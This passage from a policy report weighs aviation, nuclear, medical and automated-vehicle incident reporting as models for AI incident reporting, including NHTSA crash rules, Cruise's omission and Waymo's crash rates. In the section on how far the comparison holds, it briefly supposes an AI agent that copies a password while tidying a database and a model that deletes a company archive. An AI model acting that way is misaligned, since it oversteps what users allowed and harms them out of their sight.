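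The best-measured result comes from a very different kind of system, the data-breach laws that Kesari studied. Besides the fall in identity-theft complaints mentioned earlier, Wei and Heim describe a second finding. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. These figures are fairly persuasive because the complaints came from consumers, so companies could not improve the figures by reporting less. Still, complaints are only a proxy for thefts, and the laws probably worked through deterrence. There is much less evidence that confidential reporting reduces harm through learning, although people who propose an "ASRS for AI" usually have that kind of system in mind.

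### Nine industries compared

Wei and Heim's framework describes a reporting system by seven choices:

- its goal, learning or accountability
- who reports, and to whom
- whether it covers safety, rights or security
- how close to harm an event must come
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with the report

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a voluntary learning system in which aviation workers report safety problems, including near misses, to an agency that keeps their identities confidential and publishes the lessons. Proposals for AI incident reporting have often left such design choices open. Wei and Heim reviewed 30 articles and found that only three discussed all seven design choices they examined. Twenty-one did not mention anonymity, and 13 did not fully specify who would send or receive reports.

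One search for precedents began with 22 safety-critical industries from 11 earlier articles, and nine of them met its four criteria. Information about an industry's reporting systems had to be public, and it had to be well documented. At least two types of people or organisations had to be submitting reports, and the systems could not exist mainly for emergency response.

| Industry | What Wei and Heim report | Suggestion for AI |
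|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Separate international systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors | Different channels for different parts of the supply chain |
| Aviation | At least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different occupations | Ask each group that sees failures |
| Pesticides | Farm workers, doctors, poison centres and state agencies all contribute | Expect harm to surface far from the developer |
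| Pharmaceuticals | One main system with several forms | A single place to report, with forms for different people |
| Cybersecurity | 22 federal agencies with at least 45 requirements, some of them duplicates | Agree on a common format early |
| Dams | A database built from government, engineering and private records | Get material from industry as well as the public |
| Rail | 23 of 800 companies joined a copy of ASRS | Do not assume that companies will take part |
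| Workplace safety | Proposals for a standard report format | Let companies compare their reports |
| Healthcare | 72% of surveyed physicians would be likelier to report if courts could not obtain the reports | Settle legal protection in advance |

Wei and Heim's study is a good source of design ideas, but it cannot show that reporting works, because they chose only industries where reporting systems survived and somebody wrote about them, and they did not weigh costs against benefits. They also excluded the car industry, although it has the longest official record of AI failures.

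### Nuclear power and medicine

The nuclear power industry collects large numbers of incident reports and passes them through national and international layers. A US plant must report certain events to the national regulator. Countries then share cases through the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose reporting system for power plants is generally open only to countries that have a national system. Each layer can filter out events that matter only locally. US operators also exchange experience through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They have a strong motive to share, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

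The Aerospace Corporation assessed aviation's ASRS as a model for a nuclear reporting system and judged it successful, fairly cheap and acceptable to people throughout aviation. It recommended adopting voluntary reporting and anonymity for reporters. The assessment did not show whether such a system would have made reactors safer.

Medicine has no comparable filter. Hospitals, states and federal agencies run their own systems, and Wei and Heim found hospital reporting too decentralised to classify as they classified ASRS. Device manufacturers file an estimated 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database because the law requires them to, so the database is large but mostly contains what manufacturers recognised as reportable. Other people notice different incidents. In one emergency-room study that Wei and Heim cite, staff reports identified the most new incidents,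 but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers also helped find some.

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. They concluded that AI needed several kinds of reporting under one set of rules. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and organisations could volunteer others, and journalists, watchdogs and members of the public would have a third channel. A central authority would set minimum requirements for every agency that collected reports, and an independent board would investigate the most significant cases.

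Dixon and Frase found no significant US bill to create such a framework, and only two public databases that tried to capture every kind of AI incident. They warned that relying on state initiatives would probably produce inconsistent data. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own reporting laws, so the warning now applies to the mandatory part of the scheme Dixon and Frase proposed.

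AI resembles both the nuclear industry and health care. A few companies train the most capable models, and like nuclear operators, they could plausibly agree on definitions and compare cases in detail, although they compete for customers far more directly. The businesses that build products on those models are more like hospitals, because they are numerous and each sees only its own cases. A reporting system designed around the developers would miss much of what happens at these businesses.

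### How far the comparison with AI holds

A report about an AI model may arrive after the next model is in use, whereas a confusing taxiway stays confusing until someone repaints it. But ASRS screens reports within days, and a model's faulty behavior can last long enough for a warning to help. The gap between the first of the visa applications and the other 19 was longer than the six weeks between the two approaches to Dulles, and an early alert might have prevented the rest if someone had noticed the first one.

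Noticing a failure is the larger difficulty. The United pilots realized that they had descended too early. Someone who asks an AI agent to tidy a database may never learn that it also copied a password, and the company that trained the model may not see the user's logs. People who do notice a problem seldom report it to the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. Many reports about AI will therefore go first to the business whose name is on the product, and automated monitoring will have to find the failures that users cannot see.

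General-purpose models also cause harm across more areas than any single agency understands. The same model might give a wrong drug dose and delete a company archive, and these incidents need different experts. This seems manageable, because the US Coast Guard's National Response Center already takes many kinds of reports and routes them, sending environmental damage to the Environmental Protection Agency and rail accidents to the railroad regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks that reports uncover, without new powers specific to AI.

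Confidentiality is harder to protect in AI than in aviation. In February 2026, ASRS received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots, and a report without a name could have come from any of thousands of people. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a detailed description of an unusual failure may be enough to identify the company. Until 1995, ASRS also removed the make and model of the aircraft from its database. The reports were still useful because they were largely about human error, and pilots of any aircraft can misread a chart. An engineer trying to fix an AI failure would usually want to know which AI model and version was involved.

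The incentive to report doesn't carry over to AI either. Reporting a mistake protects a pilot's licence and livelihood, but AI engineers have no licence to lose, and much of the legal risk falls on their employers. A company would want a safe harbour, a promise that limits how others can use its report against it. A later section discusses proposals for one. Labour unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, barely exist in the AI industry.

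Supporters of the comparison can reply that its central idea does not depend on how aircraft work. People are more willing to tell the truth about their mistakes to someone who cannot punish them, and an independent analyst who sees reports from every company can spot a pattern that no single company would.

Rail is a test of that reply, and the result was discouraging. NASA runs the railroads' Confidential Close Call Reporting System on the same principles as ASRS, so the recipient is just as independent. Yet Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 US railroad companies took part, though these may employ a larger share of the workforce, and some of them withdrew because they thought the system ineffective. The way people gain access may partly explain the low participation, since any pilot can write to ASRS, whereas a railroad has to join before its employees are covered. A reporting system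 for AI could have the same problem if developers have to opt in, so it would be safer to accept reports from any employee or user from the beginning.

Reports of AI failures could be easier to verify than reports of aviation incidents. NASA's ASRS analysts must largely trust a pilot's account because they cannot repeat the approach with the same crew in the same weather. Analysts of an AI failure could check the log and replay the task if the developer kept the old version of the model and gave them access to it. That would require considerably more of developers than ASRS has ever asked of airlines.

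## Crash reports from automated vehicles

Crash reporting for automated vehicles follows nearly the opposite principles to aviation's ASRS. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of vehicles that drive themselves or share the driving with a human. The reports name the company, most of their contents become public, and the agency that receives them can fine the company and press it to recall its vehicles.

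NHTSA collects crash reports from automated vehicles through Standing General Order 2021-01. It served the first version on 108 companies in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and has amended the order three times since.

### Who has to report, and when

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, binds only the companies on its service list. The list had 106 companies in May 2026, including carmakers such as Ford, suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia, and operators of robotaxis (driverless taxis). Owners of automated cars have no duty to report anything.

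Reporting duties depend on how much of the driving the technology does. An automated driving system (ADS), which is Level 3, 4 or 5 on the industry's six-level scale, does all of the driving, at least under some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but a human must keep watching the road.

A crash on a public road falls under NHTSA's reporting rule if the car's automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. An attempt to switch the system on during that period also counts, even if it failed. NHTSA chose 30 seconds because a driver needs time to take over and may be unsure whether they or the system is driving. The window also stops a company from leaving out a crash because its software switched off just before the impact. The rule also covers crashes in which the car touched nothing but its steering or braking contributed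 to someone else's collision.

| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, but none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
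| Less damage, but the automated car was the only vehicle or struck something | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle struck the automated car | No report | No report |
| No impact | No report | No report |

The deadline runs from when the company has notice of the crash. A news story, customer complaint or lawsuit counts as notice, and the company may not wait to confirm the facts. NHTSA wants the report while the evidence is fresh and accepts that some details will be wrong. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

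Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a report as confidential business information. These are the version of the automation software, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions the company designed it for), and the free-text narrative of what happened. NHTSA treats everything else on the form as public, since police reports usually contain the same kind of information.

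### What the 2025 amendment removed

Until June 16, 2025, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, and had to update the report within ten days. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains why the agency extended the one-day deadline to five days. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, even though NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly about noteworthy crashes, so NHTSA would still hear of the worst ones quickly.

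This seems a reasonable trade, but some of the other cuts lost more information. The record no longer includes Level 2 crashes that end with a tow truck but no air bag deployment or hospital visit, or low-damage crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one. NHTSA wanted to filter out cases where the automated car was standing still, and it judged from thousands of earlier reports that those on minor crashes rarely proved useful. But a car that brakes hard for no reason also tends to get hit from behind. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to California from 2018 to 2022, and NHTSA once investigated the robotaxi company Cruise over this kind of braking. It closed that case in August 2024 after Cruise recalled its software. A similar fault might now take longer to detect, because the mildest collisions it causes would go unreported.

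Companies also no longer have to confirm each month that they had nothing to report. This saves paperwork, but when a company files nothing for a month, outsiders now cannot tell whether it had no crashes or forgot to file.

NHTSA expects the industry to spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. It assumes 9,574 reports and updates at two hours each, or about $250 per report at its wage estimates. An AI developer could probably fill in a form just as cheaply, but finding the failure would cost more.

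Early in the current administration there was speculation that NHTSA would abolish the order, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The agency has kept it, with support from groups such as Consumer Reports, whose *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting essential to oversight. The current order runs for three years from April 24, 2025, to April 2028. Another law firm, Honigman, gave the expiry date as April 2026, but that was the date for the previous version. NHTSA separately needs approval from the White House budget office to collect the reports. The last approval dated from March 2023 and covered three years, and in May 2026 the agency applied for three more.

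NHTSA also plans a regulation that would make the reporting duty permanent. According to Honigman, the agency once said the proposal might cover more types of incident and require companies to disclose their fleet sizes and mileage. NHTSA had not published the proposal by May 2026. Several organisations asked for similar changes to the order itself, but NHTSA rejected them in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). It declined to collect reports of near misses because of the burden, and mileage because the order is an early-warning system for defects and was never meant to support comparisons between companies.

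### How many crashes, and what the count leaves out

According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a June hearing, automated-vehicle companies had reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the previous twelve months. Since 2021 they had reported 218 crashes with injuries, 183 of them minor and seven serious, and two deaths. Nearly all the crashes reported since 2021 happened in California (1,352), Arizona (435) and Texas (237). The latest year accounts for roughly two-fifths of the total, although companies had stopped reporting many minor collisions by then. The main reason is probably that the fleets have grown quickly.

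In a May 2026 filing, NHTSA forecast 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year, nearly six times the Assembly's count. The agency made the forecast to estimate paperwork over the next three years and may have allowed for growth, so the Assembly's figure is a better guide to what companies have filed. For Level 2 systems, NHTSA expects 3,704 reports a year, which it says matches what it has been receiving. The two totals don't show which type of system is safer, because millions of private cars have Level 2 systems and only their more serious crashes are reportable.

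NHTSA warns against most such comparisons and lists its reasons on the page where it publishes the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

Companies do not report how many vehicles they have or how far they are driven, so the record contains no measure of exposure. For example, Tesla's Cybercabs, which are robotaxis without steering wheels, had eight crashes in their first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Calculating a crash rate would require the mileage, and even then, with only eight crashes, the rate would have a margin of error of about 70% in either direction.

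Companies also differ in how much they know about their vehicles' crashes. A robotaxi has cameras and sensors on all sides and sends its data to the operator, who learns of a crash almost at once. The maker of an ordinary car with lane-keeping and cruise control may hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and may never learn that the system was on. A manufacturer whose cars reliably send back data can therefore report more crashes than a competitor because it knows about more of them.

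NHTSA does not verify reports before publishing them. Companies have sometimes labelled an ADS as Level 2 or a Level 2 system as an ADS, and several reports can describe one crash. The agency compares the data with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to catch omissions, and it can demand more information. In May 2026 it declined to require independent verification because that would delay the reports.

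*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, uses NHTSA's files to count crashes in which air bags deployed while Tesla's driver assistance was on. There were 950 from January to September 2026, up from roughly 350 in the same period a year earlier. Crashes off the highway rose 186% to 414, and highway crashes rose 160% to 536. Better detection is unlikely to explain so large a rise, because Tesla's cars send crash data automatically. More driving is a likelier explanation, but Motorhead maintains that crashes grew faster than miles. If so, part of the reason could be that city driving, which is harder, rose from 36% to 42% of total miles. That cannot be the whole explanation, because highway crashes also increased. The mileage comes from Tesla's own safety reports, and settling the question would take independent figures for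 miles by road type, which NHTSA's order does not collect.

### From a report to a recall

NHTSA uses the reports mainly to decide what to investigate. When several reports describe a similar crash, or one describes something unusual, the agency can inspect the car, demand data from the company and open a defect investigation. An investigation can lead to a recall, which for an automated car usually means a software update.

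A crash in October 2021 led to what NHTSA called the first recall of an automated driving system. A Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. NHTSA found that the driving system had shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the impact. A diagnostic check had treated a tiny rounding error as a sign that the car had lost track of its position, and switched the system off. The 30-second rule covers this crash, but a rule that counted only systems running at the moment of impact would have excluded it. Pony.ai corrected the code, and the recall covered all three affected vehicles.

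The case covered only three vehicles, but it is close to an ideal example of incident reporting. One crash with little damage exposed a fault that tests had missed, and engineers elsewhere could check their own diagnostics for the same mistake.

A few crash reports can be enough to prompt an investigation of a Level 2 system. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after finding four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The cars that crashed were using Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which requires an attentive driver. Four crashes are too few to establish a rate, but they can suggest that the cameras fail when visibility is poor. NHTSA says Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations.

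The most prominent recent cases are harder to credit to crash reports. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company and the largest in the United States, recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Its cars have also repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and fire engines, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

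The order requires companies to report these behaviours only if something gets hit. A car that passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing has had only a near miss. NHTSA hears of such events from police, local officials, videos and complaints, and has acted on them. But these reports depend on someone noticing, mostly in places where people film robotaxis. The company's own logs would presumably show every stopped school bus its cars had passed.

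NHTSA now wants to set performance requirements for such situations and test cars against them. Morrison hopes to finish the rules before the end of President Trump's term.

### Cruise: a report that left out the worst part

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and followed its usual routine of pulling over.

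Cruise employees knew by the next morning that the car had dragged the woman. The company filed its one-day report to NHTSA that day, describing the collision and the stop but not the dragging. The ten-day update also omitted it. Such a report can mislead readers even if every statement in it is true, because a robotaxi that could not avoid a woman thrown in front of it is a very different case from one that then drags her.

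California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, accused Cruise of showing its officials the video only up to the first stop. Cruise disputed this. Its law firm concluded that staff had meant to play the whole video and let officials judge it for themselves, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some viewers from seeing the dragging. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and the company recalled the software in all 950 of its cars.

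In 2024, Cruise settled for $112,500 with California's utilities commission, which regulates paid rides, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. Cruise then admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. NHTSA's penalty was about 1% of the maximum the order allows today. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than these penalties did. It never got its driverless permit back, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

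Companies had complained that one day was too short for an accurate report, but more time would not have helped in Cruise's case. Its employees had the key fact before the first deadline, and the company still omitted it from the update. A recording obtained by a second regulator exposed the omission. A reporting system for AI developers would need something similar, such as a right to see the logs.

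Supporters of confidential reporting could instead argue that Cruise had a reason to withhold information, because the agencies receiving its account could end the round-the-clock paid service it had just won permission to run throughout San Francisco. But even ASRS would not have protected Cruise, because ASRS's promises do not cover accidents.

As part of its settlement with NHTSA, Cruise had to report exposure data regularly: how many vehicles it was running, how far they drove and whether they had a driver on board. NHTSA evidently considers mileage useful for overseeing a company it distrusts, even though it declines to require it from every company.

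### Tesla's missing narratives

The Cruise case centered on the crash narrative, which is one of the fields a company may ask to keep confidential. Tesla used this option heavily for years, so its entries in the public files, for Level 2 crashes and later for its robotaxis, showed a redaction notice instead of a narrative. Waymo and most other robotaxi companies published their narratives.

Companies can withhold the three fields that would be most useful for preventing a repeat crash: the narrative, the software version and the design conditions. Without the narrative, a reader can learn that a Tesla hit a fixed object in a car park in a certain month and that nobody was hurt, but not whether the car misjudged a kerb, a safety monitor grabbed the wheel or another driver forced it aside. The software version and the design conditions are also among the first things an engineer at another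 company would ask about.

Tesla argues that competitors could use the details to judge how well each version of its software works. This concern has some merit, because a year of candid narratives would in effect list a product's weaknesses. But Waymo has published hundreds of narratives and remains the market leader.

The procedure favours a company that requests confidentiality. Once the company ticks a box, brackets the text and sends a supporting request, NHTSA must keep the text out of the public files until its chief counsel rules. The Washington Post sued for the withheld crash data, and in 2025 Tesla asked the court to keep it confidential. In May 2026 NHTSA told commenters that federal law bars it from releasing such material, even to state governments, but that it would keep reviewing whether more could be made public. Some detail about remote operators has since become available.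 In November 2026 Motorhead counted five interventions by them in the latest reports on Tesla's robotaxis.

Redaction limits what the public can learn, whereas late reporting also affects NHTSA. In August 2025 the agency opened an inquiry into Tesla crash reports that had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection and told the agency that it had fixed the problem.

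### Waymo's crash rate and the human one

Because the crash reports are public, researchers can combine them with a company's mileage to calculate a crash rate. They have done this mostly for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily and has driven enough miles to make the calculation worthwhile. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California alone between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly.

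Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025). They took Waymo's crashes from NHTSA's files and counted only miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. For the human benchmark, they used police records from the areas where Waymo operates, restricted to similar vehicles and road types. They compared crashes with any reported injury, crashes with an air bag deployment and crashes with a suspected serious injury or death.

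Waymo's rate was significantly lower for all three outcomes. For suspected serious injuries or worse, it was 85% lower, with a 95% interval from 39% to 99%, which is wide because there were few such events. The largest reductions were in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% lower (87% to 99%) and air bag crashes 91% lower (76% to 98%). Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 types of crash.

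NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage are not reported to police. To correct for this, Waymo's researchers divide the human injury crash rate by 0.68. They do not adjust the rates for air bag deployments and serious injuries, since those crashes are less likely to go unreported. The correction is not large enough to reverse the result. For example, a Waymo injury rate 80% below the corrected benchmark would still be 71% below the uncorrected one.

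Waymo's employees wrote the paper, which is a reason for caution, but others can repeat most of the analysis because the crash counts are public and only the mileage has to come from Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has now made its own comparison. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate implies about 64 crashes. If chance were the only source of error, the true difference would lie between about 61% and 76%.

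The choice of benchmark adds further uncertainty. Waymo's 1.28 is only a third lower than the national figure that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.9 reported crashes per million miles. The national figure includes rural roads and motorways, where cars cover long distances with few crashes, so a city benchmark is fairer to a service that drives mostly in cities. But even within a city, robotaxis may drive on easier streets or at quieter hours than the people in the benchmark. Matching by location and road type partly corrects for this, but weather, time of day and robotaxis' avoidance of difficult pick-up points are harder to match.

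Another criticism is that crash data for human drivers are easy to obtain, while those for automated vehicles are much harder to sort through (Hughes, 2026, *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*). The results also vary by city. Austin was an exception to the favourable pattern, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026), while Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, reported that the gap with human drivers was widest in Phoenix. These differences could reflect difficulties with particular roads, a newer service that has had less time to adapt, or chance. A city with six crashes has a margin of error of about 80%, so it would be rash to conclude much about Austin from its figures alone.

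Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that the IIHS called Waymo's data promising but narrow. Before its members would charge less for automated miles, a trade association of mutual insurers wanted reliable claims data on how often crashes happen, how bad they are, who caused them and what repairs cost. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those against human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's property damage claims were 88% lower and its injury claims 92% lower. Claims are a useful check because they depend on an injured or aggrieved person coming forward, not on the company's diligence in filing reports. But Waymo had only two injury claims in that study, a small number on which to base an insurance price.

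By September 2026, Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). There is now strong evidence, from more than one kind of record, that its cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the roads they use. This evidence does not apply to other companies, whose mileage is smaller or unpublished, or to freeways, which made up little of the driving in these studies.

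There are still too few deaths to estimate a fatality rate precisely. The federal record since 2021 contains two across all ADS companies, which is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 over the same driving. Waymo's researchers address this by grouping deaths with serious injuries. That relies on Heinrich's assumption of common causes, which is easier to defend here because speed and angle of impact largely determine whether a collision injures or kills someone.

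## Disengagement reports and what replaced them

NHTSA declines to collect near misses, but from 2014 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated cars on public roads to report a version of them, by disclosing every disengagement. Journalists and campaigners used the reports to rank the companies, the companies objected, and the DMV abolished the reports in April 2026. The episode is probably the closest thing to an experiment in compulsory near-miss reporting for AI systems.

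### What companies had to report

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined disengagement narrowly. A company had to count a takeover if the technology had failed, or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. If the car had no driver, the company had to count a shutdown that was needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public. Routine takeovers, such as a test driver taking the wheel to stop for lunch, did not count.

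Companies filed once a year. For each disengagement, they reported the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. They also reported each car's monthly mileage, a measure of exposure that the federal crash reports lack.

Many permit holders contributed little or nothing. According to the city's transport agency, SFMTA, only 20 of the 52 companies with permits filed a report in December 2017, and eight of those had driven no miles. Some of the other 32 may have been newcomers whose first reports were not yet due, because a company's first report could cover nearly two years.

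### The ranking

People ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement. In 2019, Waymo averaged 13,219 and Cruise 12,221, according to Claims Journal (2020), which noted that the companies doubted the value of the data. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the press release for the last set of reports, describes them as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

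The campaign group Consumer Watchdog compared them anyway. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* used these figures, for the year to November 2025, to argue that Nuro's cars were not ready to carry Uber's passengers:

| | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
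| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Chance does not explain these gaps. Even with 20 events for Zoox, the true ratio between Zoox's and Waymo's disengagement rates should lie between about 2 and 5. But the ratio does not show whether Zoox had better software, easier routes, less nervous test drivers or a stricter definition of a disengagement. Waymo came second, yet it is the company with strong evidence from crashes and insurance claims that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do.

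### How a safer company can rank lower

In this invented example, firm A's software is twice as safe as firm B's on any given road. A tests in a busy city centre and tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy. B tests in quiet suburbs and tells its drivers to wait as long as they can. B also replays each takeover in simulation and reports only those in which the car would have crashed.

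| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes without a takeover, per 100,000 city miles | 5 | 10 |
| Crashes without a takeover, per 100,000 suburban miles | 1 | 2 |
| Miles tested | 100,000 (city) | 100,000 (suburbs) |
| Takeovers that prevented a crash | 5 | 2 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 45 | 2 |
| Disengagements reported | 50 | 2 |
| Miles per disengagement | 2,000 | 50,000 |

B's score is 25 times higher than A's. A factor of 2.5 comes from B's easier roads, after accounting for its worse software. The remaining factor of 10 comes from A's cautious drivers and B's selective reporting. B could defend its count under the legal definition, since safety had not "required" the other two takeovers. A could improve its score overnight by telling its drivers to hesitate, which a regulator should not want.

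Aviation's ASRS rewards a pilot for reporting a mistake. The disengagement rule did roughly the opposite, because every report lowered a public score.

The exemption for deployed fleets distorted the record further. Once a company had a permit to run a commercial service, it no longer had to report that service's miles and disengagements. Reported test miles fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* suggests that Waymo's shift from testing to deployment was the likely reason. Companies usually deploy what works and keep testing what doesn't yet, so a successful company's score could fall because its best driving was no longer counted.

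The 2025 ranking probably leaves out driverless tests as well. The three companies' miles add up to 4.7 million, nearly all of that year's testing with a driver on board. The California State Assembly counts another 4.2 million miles of driverless testing.

### What the reports could still show

A change within one company is easier to interpret than a difference between two. Nuro went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, a drop too large to be chance. The cause might be worse software, a new vehicle, harder streets or new instructions to drivers. The report doesn't show which, but a regulator who sees such a drop can ask the company about each of these.

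The reports also recorded causes. The Robot Report, a trade publication, broke down 63 disengagements from one of Waymo's annual reports:

| Cause, as Waymo classified it | Disengagements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted manoeuvre | 19 | 30% |
| Perception discrepancy | 16 | 25% |
| Hardware discrepancy | 13 | 21% |
| Software discrepancy | 9 | 14% |
| Wrong prediction of what others would do | 5 | 8% |
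| Reckless road user | 1 | 2% |

The Robot Report attributed 98.4% of the disengagements to technology. The definition of a disengagement selects for failures of the technology, which makes that figure less striking. The split between categories is more informative. Perception and prediction together account for a third of the cases and hardware for a fifth, which gives a rough idea of where the engineering was weak. But an engineer at another company could do little with the label "perception discrepancy". Without knowing what the car failed to see, at what distance and in what light, nobody could rebuild the situation as a test.

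### How the DMV came to drop them

The DMV first planned to expand the reports, and its August 2024 draft would have made them monthly and extended them to deployed fleets. A bill in the California Legislature would also have covered deployed fleets from July 2025, but these fleets stayed exempt. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2024), welcomed the monthly reports and the new duties for deployed fleets. Cyclists hoped to learn how often cyclists had been involved. CalBike's *Comments on Draft Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2024) raised the concern that the draft would not always require this information.

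Carmakers opposed the expanded requirements, which their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called "impracticable and overly burdensome" (Puro, 2024). Companies told the DMV that disengagements often happen for routine or discretionary reasons and are a weaker indicator of safety than other measures. The county transportation authority wanted to keep disengagements as one measure among several, and asked for per-mile rates of collisions, injuries, deaths, immobilised vehicles and disengagements (SFCTA, 2025).

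In December 2025 the California DMV sided with the companies, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. The DMV explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also described the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones, but the rule's text covered only failures and takeovers that safety required. If the regulator itself had come to read the definition so broadly, it is not surprising that companies read it differently from one another.

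The industry's criticism of the number was fair, but that does not mean the underlying events were worthless. Tightening the definition and reporting the type of road for the miles driven, as well as for the takeovers, would have addressed much of the criticism, though it would have required some extra paperwork.

### The rules of April 2026

The new rules took effect on April 28, 2026. What a company must report depends on its permit, as California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out:

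| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | None | Quarterly, if a human is on standby to take over |
| Immobilised vehicles | None | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Crashes | On the federal schedule | On the federal schedule | On the federal schedule |

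The clearest gain is that deployed fleets now have to report their mileage. If the DMV publishes the figures, outsiders will be able to calculate California crash rates for every company, including those that don't volunteer their mileage.

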